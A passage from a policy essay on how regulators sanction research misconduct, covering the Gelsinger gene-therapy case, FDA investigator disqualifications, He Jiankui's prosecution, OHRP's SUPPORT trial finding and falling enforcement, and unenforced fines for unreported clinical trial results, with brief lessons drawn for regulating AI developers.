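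The US attorney called the settlement "a model enforcement action" because it reached both the researchers and their institutions. That description seems generous, since the university's payment was small for an institution of its size and all three researchers had kept their university posts, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn settles gene therapy lawsuit* (2005). By then Wilson had gone five years without studying human subjects. The settlement mostly extended a ban that was already in effect, though it did let an outsider see what he did when he returned.

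Wilson said in a statement printed by The Badger Herald that the agreement let him continue his laboratory research "fully and without restriction". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (2009) reported that he was running a well-funded laboratory at the university and doing the basic animal studies that he now thought should have come before the trial. He had published the required article that February and was giving cautionary talks.

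Wilson later became one of the most influential people in gene therapy. His laboratory discovered a family of gentler viruses for carrying genes, one of which is the basis of Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019. In 2018 he warned publicly that high doses of such a virus had caused severe toxicity in monkeys and pigs, roughly the kind of warning that participants in the 1999 trial did not get. He left the university in 2024 to run two companies. There seems to be no public record of a second serious violation. If the settlement was meant to keep him from repeating the offence while preserving his scientific work, the outcome was good, although a death and a public disgrace might have made him more careful even without it.

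### How the FDA disqualifies an investigator

Wilson's case followed the usual procedure until the Justice Department took it over. The FDA can disqualify an investigator who has broken its rules, or submitted false information, either repeatedly or deliberately. The FDA's *Clinical Investigator Administrative Actions* (2010) sets out the steps:

1. Inspectors visit the site, either as a routine check or because somebody has complained. If they find serious violations that the investigator could probably correct, the FDA sends a warning letter. It need not send one before going further.
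2. If the violations look repeated or deliberate, the FDA sends a notice that opens proceedings. The investigator can explain in writing or at an informal meeting. The notice comes with a draft agreement, which the investigator can sign at any point to end the case.
3. If the FDA does not accept the explanation, it offers a hearing. A presiding officer hears both sides and recommends an outcome, and the FDA's commissioner decides.
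4. After an order, the FDA tells the investigator, the companies that sponsored the trials and the IRBs. Those companies may no longer supply the investigator with experimental products. The FDA also checks whether any continuing trial or approved product relied on unreliable data.
5. The investigator may apply for reinstatement, and must convince the commissioner that future trials will follow the rules. Otherwise the ban is permanent.

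The FDA can also agree to restrict an investigator instead of banning them. A restricted investigator can still run trials, for example under supervision or only a few at a time.

Most clinical investigators who face FDA proceedings choose to sign a consent agreement. *Oversight of Clinical Investigators* (GAO, 2009), a report by Congress's audit office, examined all 52 proceedings that the FDA opened between January 1998 and September 2008. Of the 47 that had finished, 35 ended in such an agreement and only two ended with the investigator cleared.

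The FDA disqualifies very few people. PharmTech's *Researcher disqualifications rise despite case delays* reported more than 130 disqualifications since 1964, 25 of them since 2001. The FDA disqualified about three people a year under President Obama and only two in the first three years of President Trump's first term, according to figures from the journal *Science* quoted by MEAWW. OpenSanctions' *Debarred Companies and Individuals* now counts 232 people in the FDA's public database, including people whom the FDA restricted, cleared or has yet to decide on. The number actually disqualified is probably between 150 and 200.

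For comparison, the FDA inspected fewer than one percent of about 350,000 trial sites in the fiscal years 2000 to 2005, according to Health Imaging's *Scrutinized FDA bars larger number of clinical trial investigators*. An investigator who causes a death or angers a colleague is much more likely to be inspected than that figure suggests, but this is probably not true of one who quietly enrolls ineligible patients.

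The process also takes a long time. GAO found a median of 1.1 years from the opening notice to the end of the case, with a range from 26 days to more than ten years. Cases took longer when investigators contested them, and two that went through a full hearing to a commissioner's decision took 9.5 and 10.2 years. The median understates the delay because it counts only from the FDA's notice. A rough estimate from GAO's dates, using the first 13 investigators on its list whom the FDA disqualified or restricted, shows that the gap between inspection and outcome was typically four to five years and at most 13. The violations happened even earlier than the inspections. Wilson's case took five years, which was fairly normal for its time.

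The median case took 2.8 years if it was opened between 1998 and 2001, but half a year if it was opened from 2006 on. Some of that improvement is only apparent, because a slow case opened in 2007 could not have finished by the time of GAO's review. Investigators may keep running trials until the FDA issues an order, so for dangerous investigators the delay matters more than the eventual penalty.

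GAO also found that someone whom the FDA had disqualified for misconduct in a drug trial could still test medical devices, and vice versa. The FDA closed this gap in 2012, according to *FDA Announces Additional Restrictions on Disqualified Clinical Investigators* (Gaffney, 2012). Banning people from working on one kind of product leaves them free to work on others, so a regulator banning someone from training language models would also have to consider robotics and biology models.

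### Whether sanctioned investigators offend again

Some investigators repeat violations after a warning. In one letter opening disqualification proceedings, the FDA reminded an investigator that it had sent a warning in November 1993 about a breached halt and poor records, and said that the same violations appeared to have happened again. The best available evidence on how common this is comes from FDA staff.

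*An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) followed 90 investigators who had received a letter about serious violations between October 2010 and September 2015. Most of the letters were warnings or milder notices, and ten opened disqualification proceedings. By the follow-up, 63 of the 90 had stopped running drug trials. The FDA had disqualified eight of them, 17 had retired or resigned, two had moved to a junior role in trials and one had died. The other 35 gave no information about their plans.

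The FDA inspected the remaining 27 again and found no new serious violations. Sixteen had no violations at all and 11 had lesser ones. Nine of those 11 had repeated a kind of violation from the original letter.

Twenty-seven investigators are too few for the absence of serious findings among them to show much. About 5 percent of investigator inspections in the study period ended in a serious finding. At that rate, the FDA would have expected one or two among the 27, with about a one in four chance of finding none. Their rate of lesser violations, 41 percent, was also close to the 39 percent for everyone the FDA inspected. These results suggest that investigators who continued working after a serious letter became roughly as compliant as their peers. That is a real improvement for people who had just failed badly, though part of it may be due to chance, since anyone selected because of an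 unusually bad inspection will tend to do better at the next.

The follow-up inspections are also an imperfect measure, because inspectors who had become more lenient in general would have been more lenient with these 27 as well. Serious findings fell from about 6 percent of FDA inspections under Obama to less than 1 percent in Trump's first three years, according to the *Science* investigation discussed in Legal Planet's *Toxic Releases?* (2020). Jung and colleagues counted follow-ups until November 2018, nearly two years into Trump's term.

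The study's most important finding may be that 70 percent of the sanctioned investigators stopped running trials. A sanction that makes people stop prevents repeat violations very effectively, whether or not it teaches them anything. But many investigators run only one trial anyway, and Jung and colleagues had no comparison group of unsanctioned investigators to show how many would have stopped regardless.

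### He Jiankui's forged approval and his prison sentence

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In November 2018, just before a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection in such cases, so the experiment exposed the children to unknown risks for very little benefit.

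Unlike Wilson, who departed from a valid approval, He Jiankui never had one. Investigators from Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that he had forged his ethics approval, which carried the name of a private hospital in Shenzhen. He had also arranged for other men to take blood tests in place of the prospective fathers, because Chinese rules bar people with HIV from using assisted reproduction. The oversight system did not detect any of this, and the authorities began investigating after he had announced his work publicly.

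On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000. It also convicted two collaborators, sentencing Zhang Renli to two years in prison and Qin Jinzhou to 18 months, suspended. The state news agency Xinhua reported that all three pleaded guilty and that the court confirmed a second woman had given birth to a third gene-edited child. The hearing was closed to the public, so outsiders rely largely on official summaries.

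The authorities also banned the three for life from working in assisted reproduction, applying for permission to use human genetic material, and applying for public research money. These bans come closest to the FDA's disqualification. They matter more than the prison term for preventing a repeat, because they remained in force after the prison term ended in 2022.

The charge was meant for unlicensed doctors. Prosecutors used it because China's 2003 guidelines, which forbade implanting genetically altered embryos, carried no serious penalty. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, now makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. A new civil code requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. In 2023 the government extended its ethics review rules beyond hospitals to universities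 and research institutes, though critics noted that private companies might still not be covered. Guidelines from July 2024 repeated the ban on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

### What He Jiankui did after prison

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and by the end of that year had announced a laboratory in Beijing to develop a cheap gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The therapy would treat existing patients without making changes their children could inherit, so it would not repeat the worst of what he had done.

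In February 2023 Hong Kong gave He Jiankui a visa under a scheme to attract talented workers. His criminal conviction was well known, but the application form had not asked about convictions. Once the press noticed, Hong Kong cancelled the visa, opened an investigation into whether he had made false statements, and began asking applicants about criminal convictions.

He returned to embryo research that summer with a proposal to test an edit that might protect against Alzheimer's disease. He said he would use embryos unable to develop and would not start a pregnancy. A private university in Wuhan later hired him, and in 2024 he told the Mainichi Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, that he had resumed embryo research and was following the rules. By 2025 he was promoting himself on social media as a pioneer held back by ethics, and he said the authorities had taken his passport.

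He Jiankui is not known to have started another pregnancy with an edited embryo, so in that narrow sense the sanction has worked. But he has not accepted that his work was wrong, as Wilson did in his article, and he has returned to the same field. His laboratory work on embryos is legal if he has the necessary approvals. The need for a fertility clinic probably keeps him from going further, because any Chinese clinic that helped him would now be committing a crime. This suggests that the new law and the lifetime ban restrain him more than the memory of prison does.

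### Whether to punish individuals

Two cases are not enough to conclude that the gentle sanction reformed Wilson and the harsh one failed to reform He Jiankui. Wilson had an outstanding career to return to and strong reasons to behave, while He Jiankui had lost his post and his reputation before he was tried. Their offences also differed greatly. Someone who forges an approval is presumably less likely to respond to training and a monitor than someone who misreports side effects in a trial that regulators know about.

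The effects on colleagues and institutions are easier to compare. In Pennsylvania, the investigation extended to two senior collaborators. The university made training compulsory for everyone running trials and created an office that checks consent, side effects and adherence to the protocol in high-risk studies. Children's National raised its IRB's staff from two to five and sent an advocate to watch researchers obtain consent at least once per protocol. These checks would have had a fair chance of catching the problems in Wilson's trial. In Shenzhen, the university dismissed He Jiankui and said that it had known nothing. China changed its national rules, but the university faced no publicly known penalty, even though the consent form had named it as the project's funder.

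Blaming one person can let an institution off lightly, which is a serious argument against relying on individual sanctions. If the authorities treat a breach as the crime of a rogue scientist, nobody needs to ask why the checks around that scientist failed. The IRB at Wilson's institution renewed his trial year after year based on his own summaries. Removing him would not have stopped the IRB from relying on the next investigator's summaries in the same way.

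Personal sanctions may also encourage concealment. A researcher who expects a lifetime ban for admitting a severe reaction has more reason to hide it, especially while the FDA inspects so few sites. The remedy is to punish concealment much more heavily than the original mistake. The FDA's test partly does this by singling out deliberate violations and false reports.

However, an institutional penalty often misses the person who made the decision. Half a million dollars was a minor expense for the University of Pennsylvania, while Wilson could not sponsor a trial for five years. Executives can treat a company's fine as a cost of doing business because shareholders bear it, but they bear a personal ban themselves. Personal bans also keep the offender away from the activity, even if they deter nobody.

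The evidence that these sanctions deter others is weak. The Inquirer described gene therapy as having "shriveled and retrenched" after Gelsinger's death, but fear of side effects and loss of funding would explain that just as well as fear of the FDA would. In June 2019, after the scandal in China but before the verdict, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but that he would ask for permission first. He is not known to have gone ahead. By late 2025 a few American startups were openly raising money to study embryo editing, so He Jiankui's prison sentence did not end interest in it, but it may have persuaded people to look for a legal route.

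Some American lawmakers also want to be able to imprison or ban individuals who work in AI. Deciding whom to charge would be difficult, because hundreds of people work on a frontier model and each can say that somebody else was responsible for staying within the limits. Wilson made much the same argument, but it did not help him because he had signed a statement in June 1997 that made him answerable for the whole trial. A regulator that wants to be able to sanction individuals at an AI developer should have a senior person sign a similar statement before the training run starts, because otherwise it will probably end up punishing whichever engineer's involvement is best documented.

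## A finding without a sanction: the SUPPORT trial and the decline of enforcement

OHRP normally makes institutions correct the violations it finds. In 2013 it found that the consent forms for SUPPORT, a large trial in premature babies, had left out serious risks. Three months later it upheld the finding but stopped enforcement. By then OHRP was opening far fewer investigations than around 2000, when it and its predecessor were halting research at major universities.

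### The trial

Very premature babies often need extra oxygen, and doctors have argued for decades about how much to give. In the 1940s hospitals gave it freely, and over 12,000 babies developed an eye disease now called retinopathy of prematurity, which can scar the retina and cause blindness. Hospitals cut back in the 1950s, and far fewer children went blind. But a 1973 analysis estimated that restricting oxygen may have caused 16 deaths for each child whose sight it saved, so hospitals became more generous again. OHRP told this history in its determination letter of 7 March 2013, which HHS published.

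The Surfactant, Positive Pressure, and Oxygenation Randomized Trial (SUPPORT) was meant to find a better balance. NIH paid for it, and hospitals at more than 20 sites enrolled about 1,300 babies between 2004 and 2009. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) led the oxygen part of the trial. Doctors at these hospitals usually kept a baby's oxygen saturation, the share of hemoglobin carrying oxygen, between 85 and 95 percent. The researchers randomly assigned each baby to a target in the lower (85 to 89 percent) or upper (91 to 95 percent) part of that range. Splitting the range made it easier to detect any difference in outcomes.

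Among the survivors, 8.6 percent of the lower group and 17.9 percent of the upper group developed severe eye disease. But 19.9 percent of the lower group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2 percent of the upper group. The researchers estimated that the lower range caused about one extra death for every two cases of severe eye disease it prevented. The safety boards of similar trials in Britain, Australia and New Zealand pooled their data with SUPPORT's. Babies in the upper group were again more likely to survive, and the British and Australian trials stopped early.

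### What the consent forms left out

OHRP received a complaint about SUPPORT in May 2011, two years after the last baby was enrolled and too late to protect anyone in the trial. It took the case anyway because NIH was funding more and more trials of this kind, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Human Research Protections' Evaluation* (2014). The complaint alleged that the design was unethical and that the parents had not given informed consent. OHRP investigated only the consent allegation, and only at UAB.

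OHRP found that UAB's form failed to describe the foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. The form listed less eye disease from lower oxygen as a possible benefit. The only risk it listed for the oxygen part of the trial was that the sensor might damage the baby's skin. The template the hospitals worked from stated that there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby". OHRP compared the forms from all the sites and found that none listed death as a risk and only two listed blindness.

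OHRP found fault with the researchers' disclosure. It did not accuse them of giving oxygen outside the approved ranges or of enrolling babies whom the protocol excluded, as Wilson and Rutherford had enrolled excluded adults. Their IRBs had approved the consent forms they used. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that followed its own safety framework but gave an incomplete description of its model's risks to the people who had to decide whether to accept them.

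UAB had investigated itself in 2011 and found no violation, but it did not appeal the determination letter. At first, both the case and its remedy were ordinary. On 22 March 2013, UAB told OHRP that it had already revised its consent form template, added a protocol checklist, and reminded IRB staff that forms must describe every risk, even when the treatment is standard.

### The protest and the suspended remedy

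On 10 April the advocacy group Public Citizen publicized the letter and complained that OHRP had demanded too little. Leading researchers and bioethicists then argued in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that OHRP should not have found a violation. NIH's director co-wrote an article supporting them, while other physicians and bioethicists defended OHRP.

The trial's defenders argued that both ranges were standard care, so joining the trial could not have added to a baby's risk. They said that when the trial began, no recent research had linked the lower range to more deaths, and that babies this premature were in great danger in any case. Some of the SUPPORT researchers had even suggested that the trial could have gone ahead without parental consent. NIH worried that the finding would affect how researchers compared standard treatments for every other disease.

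OHRP (2013) answered these arguments in a second letter to UAB, dated 4 June. It pointed out that standard care was a range within which doctors chose what seemed best for each baby, and that the trial replaced their choice with a random one. One participating hospital normally kept babies' oxygen saturation between 88 and 94 percent. A baby who joined the trial there had more than a one in four chance of being kept between 85 and 88 percent, a level the hospital's doctors would otherwise have tended to avoid.

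OHRP also thought the risk of death was foreseeable, though it acknowledged that the researchers had not expected a difference in deaths and that recent evidence had not shown one. Cole and colleagues had outlined the thinking behind SUPPORT and its sister trials in 2003, and they wanted a trial large enough to settle "real concerns about the safety of lower oxygen tensions". The consent form for the New Zealand trial warned parents that too little oxygen for long periods might make a baby less likely to survive. OHRP said it would probably have made no finding about the risk of death if UAB had used similar wording.

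OHRP had the better argument about what parents should have been told. A possible difference in deaths that was important enough to study should have been mentioned. The defenders had a stronger case that UAB did not deserve punishment, since more than 20 IRBs had approved forms with similar gaps. The boards had started from the same template, which makes their approvals weaker evidence that the rule was unclear, but OHRP itself conceded that there was "justification for an incomplete understanding" of how the rule applied.

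In the June letter, OHRP upheld its finding and stressed that it had never thought the trial's design unethical. It suspended all compliance action against UAB and said it would take no further action over trials with similar designs until it had produced guidance, which it promised to do promptly.

The hold made little difference to UAB, which had already reported its changes. It mattered more for everyone else, because OHRP had in effect stopped enforcing part of the consent rule for a whole class of trials. OHRP held a public meeting in August 2013 and published draft guidance in October 2014. When it closed the case on 16 May 2025, in a letter that HHS published, it cited only that draft. OHRP named no corrective action in the letter and expressed regret for the time the case had taken. A regulator can reasonably suspend enforcement while it clarifies an unclear rule, but it should set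 an end date for the suspension.

### Whether OHRP yielded to NIH

NIH had paid for the trial and belongs to the same department as OHRP. It raised its objections with OHRP in mid-April 2013 and later that month urged OHRP to reverse the finding. NIH officials and others in the department also suggested edits to drafts of the June letter.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Report of OIG Review of Allegations of Interference in OHRP Compliance Determination* (2014) relied largely on emails between NIH and OHRP. The investigators found arguments in the emails but no orders. Sometimes NIH's view seemed to have prevailed and sometimes OHRP's, and the officials involved acknowledged that the final decision was OHRP's. The investigators found no sign that NIH had tried to influence the original finding in March.

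Nobody had broken a rule, because no rule protected OHRP from this kind of pressure. No law makes the office independent, and no statute mentions it by name. The investigators found nothing that would have stopped the Secretary of HHS from ordering OHRP to reach a particular conclusion.

In *Whitewash*, his response for Public Citizen, Carome said that NIH officials and some of the trial's own researchers had been able to edit a letter that should have been independent. He accepted that this might have been legal but thought it unethical, and wanted Congress to make OHRP an independent agency. According to a separate statement by Carome, an HHS spokesman had earlier said that NIH was only correcting "incomplete information" and that such contact was not uncommon.

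The Inspector General's office defended the practice by noting that auditors routinely show drafts to the people they audit. Under the auditing standards it cited, however, auditors should also report what those people said. NIH's suggestions were in internal emails, which Public Citizen had to obtain through a freedom of information request. If OHRP had published NIH's comments with its own reply, readers could have judged whether NIH had persuaded OHRP or pressured it.

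Three years later the HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed OHRP's whole record and concluded that it generally acted independently. Since 2000 OHRP had changed only one finding in 492 evaluations, because the institution had supplied new evidence. Of the 45 recently evaluated institutions that replied to the Inspector General's survey, none disagreed that OHRP had been independent of them and of the agency funding the research.

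These results are less reassuring than they sound. Institutions have little reason to complain that their regulator is too close to their funder. Members of the research community had challenged OHRP's determinations in only three of the 492 evaluations, but each time OHRP kept the finding and revised the corrective actions. Three cases are very few, but they suggest that outside pressure affects the remedy, which a count of reversed findings does not measure.

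The Inspector General's office also thought the public dispute over SUPPORT might have made OHRP more cautious. In one later case, OHRP wanted documents from NIH about a study that had not yet enrolled anyone. It asked the Assistant Secretary for Health, to whom it reports, for permission to request them, and by April 2017 it still did not have the documents. NIH reports directly to the Secretary, so it outranks OHRP. HHS also sets OHRP's budget, which had stayed at about $6.9 million a year since 2000.

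On this evidence, OHRP maintained its finding that UAB had broken the rules but backed down on what the consequences should be. An AI regulator would be exposed to the same pressure if it were part of a department that also funded frontier developers or depended on their models.

### How far enforcement fell

Between 2000 and 2003, OHRP received 487 allegations and opened evaluations for 195 of them, or 40 percent. Between 2012 and 2015, it received 456 and opened evaluations for 22, or 5 percent. Determination letters fell from 146 in 2002 to 16 in 2010. In 2025, OHRP posted ten letters on the list kept by HHS, the last three dated 16 May.

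OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, a page of more recent quarterly counts, lists 17 active cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2019 and 11 in the last quarter of fiscal 2024. The count was down to two by the third quarter of fiscal 2025 and was three in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. There were therefore two steep falls, in the late 2000s and in 2025, with a slower decline between them.

Some of the first fall is an artefact. OHRP inherited a large backlog of allegations when it opened in 2000, so its early output was unusually high. A single case can also produce several letters. OHRP later began to investigate only the lead institution in multi-site studies and send copies of its letter to the other sites. SUPPORT therefore counts as one evaluation, although OHRP thought the forms from every site were deficient. None of this comes close to explaining a fall from 40 percent to 5 percent.

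### Why it fell

There is little sign that enforcement declined because institutions became better at following the rules. OHRP did not give this reason when asked about the decline in 2011, and it received about as many allegations a year from 2012 to 2015 as from 2000 to 2003. Institutions must also report their own serious problems to OHRP, which handled 294 of these reports in 2000 and 1,156 in 2014. OHRP thought its guidance might have encouraged more reporting, so the increase does not prove that conduct got worse.

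OHRP also lost jurisdiction. By 2007 only about three quarters of institutions still voluntarily applied the federal rules to all their research, down from more than 90 percent. From about 2004, OHRP usually referred allegations to the FDA if they concerned FDA-regulated trials without HHS funding. The share of allegations outside OHRP's jurisdiction rose from 10 percent in 2006 to 54 percent in 2015. If the 10 percent figure held throughout the earlier period and the 54 percent figure throughout the later one, the share of allegations within its jurisdiction that OHRP formally investigated still fell from about 44 percent to about 10 percent.

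OHRP officials gave a very different account when the HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed them about SUPPORT. They said that only 5 to 10 allegations a year fell within their jurisdiction. If so, OHRP was formally investigating most of the allegations it could. But they also estimated the total at 80 to 100 allegations a year, while OHRP's own tracking system recorded 134 for 2013. The system's figures are probably more reliable than the officials' estimates.

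A deliberate shift to informal methods explains more of the decline. OHRP told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it had chosen to open fewer evaluations, to save resources and concentrate on cases that raised broad policy questions. It handled more of the other cases by contacting the institution directly. OHRP also changed its written procedures. In an older version, evaluations "occur in response to" substantive allegations, while in a later one they occur "at OHRP's discretion".

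Carome (2017) attacked this policy in *Outrage of the Month*. He pointed out that contacting the institution was already one of the first steps of a formal evaluation, so it was hardly an alternative to one. He also argued that some of the worst violations, such as research without IRB approval, would be passed over because they raise no new policy question. Informal handling also left complainants without a formal answer or an appeal. Carome had run OHRP's compliance division when it was most active, so he was partly defending his own record, but these are good objections. An informal call may be the best way to get a participant an overdue payment, but it is a poor response to a case like that of the surgeon who operated without IRB approval.

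Staff shortages do not explain the first fall. Between 2005 and 2009, OHRP's compliance division shrank only from 5.5 full-time posts to 4.5, while the number of allegations that led to an evaluation dropped from 43 to 5. In 2011 a spokeswoman denied that money or staffing had limited OHRP's oversight. But the division was small enough that a few demanding cases could occupy its staff. In 2011, UAB's reply about SUPPORT went unreviewed for more than four months because nobody was free. By 2017 the division had four staff, half its earlier peak.

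Staffing is a much better explanation for the second fall. According to Public Citizen, OHRP shrank to about 10 staff in the spring of 2025, compared with about 40 at full strength. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that HHS dismissed the director, Molly Klote, in July after six months in the job. Meanwhile, complaints were rising. OHRP received 47 about research on people in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, more than in all of fiscal 2023, and had three active cases.

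Pressure from funders over SUPPORT cannot have caused the first fall either, because OHRP opened evaluations for only five of the allegations it received in 2009, four years before the dispute. It opened three for allegations received in 2013 and six for those received in 2015, so the dispute had no visible effect on the number of evaluations. Such pressure is more likely to affect which cases OHRP avoids and what it asks for at the end of an evaluation.

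### What the counts show about deterrence

The expected penalty for breaking the rules almost certainly fell. An allegation was about one-eighth as likely to lead to a formal evaluation in 2012 to 2015 as in 2000 to 2003, or about one-quarter as likely after allowing for lost jurisdiction. Nothing in OHRP's record suggests that penalties grew to make up for this. Institutions could have noticed the decline, because their compliance staff read the determination letters closely and used them for training. Carome thought OHRP had signaled to them that it probably wouldn't formally investigate even serious violations.

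It is much harder to say whether researchers broke the rules more often as a result. OHRP counts allegations, and their number depends on how willing people are to complain. Some suspected violations go unreported because people fear retaliation, according to *Human subject protections in clinical research*, the law firm Bricker's summary of another Inspector General report. People may also stop complaining when complaints seem to have no effect. A steady number of allegations could therefore hide an increase or decrease in violations.

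The histories of individual institutions don't settle the matter either. OPRR halted research at UAB around 2000. In April 2003, UAB told OHRP that one of its studies had enrolled three people after the IRB barred new participants until the consent form was changed (OHRP, 2003). OHRP also inspected UAB on site and wrote to it about the visit in March 2004, the year SUPPORT began. OHRP issued its SUPPORT finding in 2013 and later investigated a complaint about spilled mercury at UAB, which it closed in 2020 without finding a violation.

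The SUPPORT forms are poor evidence that sanctions failed to reform the institution. The same gap appeared in the forms at Duke, which had set up additional IRBs after its own shutdown, and at other hospitals in the trial that had never been shut down. The shutdowns had taught IRBs to hold proper meetings and keep minutes, but that does not help much when every board misjudges the same risk.

Random inspections would give a better measure, because they do not depend on complaints. OHRP completed only 46 evaluations without a prior complaint between 2000 and 2015, about three a year, and it did not choose the institutions at random. At that rate, evaluating all 13,000 institutions once would have taken over 4,000 years. According to Defino, Klote persuaded an NIH official in 2025 to pay for audits of NIH-funded research even where no one had complained. The agreement was only verbal, and the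 plan ended when the official suddenly retired.

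## Fines that exist but are not collected: unreported clinical trial results

OHRP usually learns of a violation only when somebody complains, but anyone can check a public database to see when the sponsor of a clinical trial (the company, university or person responsible for it) has failed to publish the results. The FDA can seek a fine of thousands of dollars a day for this failure. Sponsors still owe results for thousands of trials, and the FDA has no record of ever fining one of them.

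### The duty to report

Trials that go badly for a product are less likely to appear in medical journals, so doctors who rely on journals get too favorable a picture of the product. Congress tried to correct this with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which requires sponsors to register trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a website run by the National Library of Medicine. Sponsors must also post a summary of results there within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers last examine a participant for the main outcome. Some sponsors can get more time, for example while they seek approval for a new product.

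The law covers trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest drug trials or small feasibility studies of devices. For years people disagreed about which trials that included. A rule in force since January 2017 settled most of the disagreement, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 15 percent of recently registered studies appear to be covered.

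The original penalty was up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor had not corrected them within 30 days of a formal notice, according to Certara's *New FDA Guidance on Penalties Relating to ClinicalTrials.gov*. By late 2025, inflation had raised the daily fine to $14,724 per study, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of academic centers. That comes to about $5.4 million a year for a single trial. NIH can also withhold grants from researchers who owe results, but *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, a paper by the advocacy group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, reports that it had done so only twice.

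### How many sponsors comply

The most careful measurement, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020), covered the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9 percent of these trials, and for 63.8 percent when late reports are included. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. The study left out any trial that the law might not cover, so it probably undercounted the violations.

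The HHS Office of Inspector General then audited 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020. Results were late or missing for more than half, according to UAEM, and NIH had continued to fund new research by people who owed results.

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The missing share was 36 percent in 2019, and *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) put it at 23 percent, but the methods behind these figures differ too much to show a trend. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* pointed out that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined, which matters because older trials have had more time to report late. A January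 2025 study, described in Tidmarsh's *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, provides better evidence of some improvement. It found that reporting rose after the 2017 rule, particularly for NIH-funded trials.

The FDA's own inspections suggest much better compliance. The agency inspected more than 430 sponsors between 2017 and October 2023 and found few violations of the reporting law. But inspectors probably visit organizations that are good at paperwork more often than they visit a doctor who ran one trial and moved on.

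### From a reminder to a fine

The FDA uses software to look for trials with missing results by combining the public registry with its own confidential files. Its staff then check by hand whether the law covers each trial. If it seems to, the FDA can take the following steps.

| Step | What it does | Number so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Asks the sponsor to comply before the FDA considers formal action | Messages about more than 3,000 trials, all sent on 30 March 2026 |
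| Preliminary notice | Warns of a possible violation and says that the FDA will review the trial again after 30 days | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | States publicly that the sponsor broke the law and gives it 30 days to correct this | 8 by July 2026 |
| Fine | Charges the sponsor for the violation, and for each further day of delay | None by July 2026 |

The count of preliminary notices comes from *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The FDA's public table of formal notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, has an empty column for fines. There may now be ten formal notices, since *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the FDA sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

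The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, 14 years after the law passed. It went to Acceleron, a drug company that had completed a trial of a drug called dalantercept in June 2017 and missed its 2018 deadline for reporting the results. Acceleron had ignored a preliminary notice sent in July 2020, and its results were almost three years late by the time the FDA sent the formal one.

In 2023 UAEM asked the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored a formal notice. The FDA (2024) refused, saying that its staff had to check each trial manually and also handle inspections and other violations that might matter more to public health. To impose a fine, it would have to gather evidence, find witnesses and prove its case at a hearing. The sponsor could then appeal to a board within HHS, and then to a federal court.

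These are decent reasons for avoiding fines. The FDA has also had few sponsors to fine, because it had closed six of the eight formal cases by July 2026. The daily fine starts only after a sponsor has had a formal notice for 30 days, and hardly any sponsors have received one, so UAEM's claim that the FDA has failed to collect $46 billion in fines it is due is misleading. Enforcement mostly fails before fines can apply, because the FDA sends so few preliminary notices.

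### What sponsors did after a letter

Sponsors who receive a letter nearly always respond. FDA commissioner Califf wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* (December 2023) that more than 90 percent of over 100 preliminary notices had led the sponsor to fix the problem. By then, the FDA had also resolved all five formal cases it had opened. Craven (2021), in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*, reported that researchers led by Reshma Ramachandran at Yale obtained 57 early preliminary notices about missing results and found a median time to submission of 22 days. Formal notices drew faster responses than preliminary ones in the 32 cases that Curtin and colleagues examined.

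But the 90 percent figure overstates what the letters achieve. The FDA writes only to sponsors who seem not to have reported, so their compliance starts at roughly zero and can only go up. Some of them would have reported without a letter. Finding out how many would require a control group of similar sponsors who got no letter, and the FDA has never published such a comparison.

The *Lancet* study gives a rough estimate of how often sponsors report late results without a letter. Sponsors missed the deadline for 2,487 trials, and by September 2019 they had reported results for 964 of them, or 39 percent. The FDA was sending almost no letters at the time. It had sent a first wave in 2013 and 2014 and did not send many more until 2020. If about 39 percent of late trials are reported without a letter, the letters raised reporting by around 50 percentage points.

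This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of those 2,487 trials had just become overdue, so more of their sponsors would have reported results if the researchers had waited longer. But a sponsor like Acceleron had let two years pass before the FDA wrote, and was presumably less likely than average to report unprompted.

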